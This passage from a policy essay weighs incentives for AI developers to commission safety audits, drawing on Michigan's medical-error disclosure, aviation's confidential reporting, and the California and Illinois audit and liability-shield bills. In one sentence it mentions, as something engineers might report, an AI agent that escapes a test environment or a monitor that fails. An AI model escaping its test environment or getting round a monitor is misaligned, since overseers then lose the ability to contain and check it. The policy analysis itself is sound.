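In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors. It investigated each case, apologised and offered compensation when its care had been at fault, and defended itself when it thought the care had been reasonable. Many hospitals feared that such disclosure would lead to lawsuits.

Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took 0.95 years to resolve, down from 1.36.

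The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. In a better test published in 2018, Kachalia and colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. The programmes improved the trend in new claims at some hospitals and did not make liability worse at any of them. The fear that candour will lead to many more lawsuits therefore looks exaggerated, though the evidence that it greatly reduces them comes mostly from Michigan.

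It is less clear whether patients gained. The Michigan system's spending on compensation fell by more than half, which could mean it settled fairly and early, or that some patients accepted less than a court would have awarded.

Candour seems to work better when it comes with an offer of compensation. Many states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, which protects the doctor but gives the patient no compensation. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce the risk of malpractice suits, and that doctors who don't perform surgery faced more suits under them.

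An AI developer could copy the Michigan approach when its model harms an identifiable person or business. Hugging Face, for instance, asked OpenAI for records and computing power after the attack. It is much less useful when a developer has skipped a safety test but not yet hurt anyone, because there is nobody to apologise to or compensate.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

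The US responded in 1976 with a confidential reporting system. Pilots and others send reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA can't punish anyone. The aviation regulator also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

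Such protection can change behaviour quickly. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to aviation staff who reported mistakes. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the promise of protection may explain only part of the increase.

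More reports don't prove that flying became safer, and these systems protect individuals rather than companies. A pilot who reports an error may escape a fine, but injured passengers can still sue the airline. A similar system for AI would suit engineers who notice a failed monitor or an agent that escapes a test environment. It would not give their employer a reason to commission an audit.

### Comparing the remedies

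The table shows the invented example under several possible remedies, assuming that the developer repairs every flaw the auditor finds. For delayed publication, the reputational cost is also assumed to fall from $5 million to $1 million because the flaw is reported after the repair.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm | Harm that nobody compensates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
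| No audit | $4 million | $20 million | $16 million |
| Audit and immediate publication | $6.1 million | $11 million | $7.9 million |
| Audit and delayed publication | $3.7 million | $11 million | $7.9 million |
| Audit reported only to government | $2.2 million | $11 million | $8.8 million |
| Audit with full immunity | $3 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Immunity for publishing a safety plan, no audit | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |

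The assumption about repairs makes secrecy and immunity look better. If the finding is public, repairing the flaw reduces expected compensation from $10 million to $2.5 million, so the developer would spend up to $7.5 million on the repair. If the finding stays confidential and doesn't help claimants, the repair is worth only $3 million to the developer. With full immunity, the repair is worth nothing, so the developer might leave the flaw in place.

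### Making everyone have an audit

A compulsory audit produces the second row of the table even if the developer objects. Companies can no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant, so they take more care. Published findings also give victims evidence. Compulsory audits also reduce the disadvantage of being the only company with a bad report.

The largest developers have asked for compulsory rules. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for blocking the release of models that fail. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports, including whether the redactions were appropriate. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new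 AI auditing laws* (2026). These positions are consistent with the worry about voluntary audits, since companies that already host evaluators would benefit if their rivals had to host them too. But the companies may also want one set of federal rules instead of many state ones.

Requiring audits by law does less to make people candid. According to GovAI's paper, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or would lose money if a release were delayed. Anonymous surveys and private interviews can help. The Illinois law also lets developers promise very little in their frameworks and exempts smaller companies.

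### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would limit developers' liability in return for accepting scrutiny. Under the original version of California's SB 813, a private organisation approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). If a certified model then injured someone, certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

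The committee's staff objected that immunity would remove the reason to keep looking for risks after certification. In their example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and uses it anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency.

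The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the claimant produced evidence that it hadn't. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring back a version with different legal protection. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later dropped the presumption.

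Governor Newsom signed a cut-down version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving verification organisations, but doesn't require anyone to have an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts would probably have treated audits that way already, so the law preserves victims' claims but gives a nervous developer little extra reason to volunteer for an audit.

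The stronger version may return elsewhere. The Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* page lists a bill to license similar organisations. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, a witness at a hearing described a draft provision that would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court.

The Illinois General Assembly considered a liability shield that required no audit. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person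 did it. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

This would have made the fear of audits more reasonable. An auditor might discover that the developer had not followed its protocol, or might warn of a danger that the developer then failed to fix, which would be evidence of recklessness. In either case, the developer could lose its shield. A developer that avoided auditors would be much more likely to keep its shield, and the victims of a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness would get nothing from it.

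OpenAI backed SB 3444, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The poll question he described was broader than the bill, which covered only catastrophes. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which made audits compulsory.

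Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. A better bargain might be modelled on the rules for nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for accidents. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards. Nuclear operators also have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which can now pay out more than $16 billion. Victims therefore give up unlimited claims but have a good chance of being paid, whereas SB 3444 did not set up a fund for victims.

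### Delay and confidential reporting

Delaying publication until the developer has fixed the fault works well in the invented example because it reduces the damage to the developer's reputation without weakening anyone's claim. It may also make employees more candid, since they can discuss an unfixed weakness without giving attackers instructions. But the delay needs a deadline. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that software companies were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a vulnerability became public. A developer that can postpone publication indefinitely is under much less pressure to fix the fault, and people may rely on an unsafe model in the meantime.

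Confidential reporting to government avoids most of the reputational harm. California's SB 53 already provides a channel for this, letting companies and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Developers also send that agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an embedded assessment could supply evidence for those summaries.

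The Californian channel lacks two features that encourage pilots to report. It doesn't promise lighter penalties to a company that reports a fault, and it doesn't publish anonymised accounts that other companies could learn from quickly. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymised account might be easy to trace.

Confidentiality harms victims most if they never learn that the report exists. The state could reduce this harm by keeping reports private only for a fixed period and requiring developers to preserve the underlying evidence for any later lawsuit.
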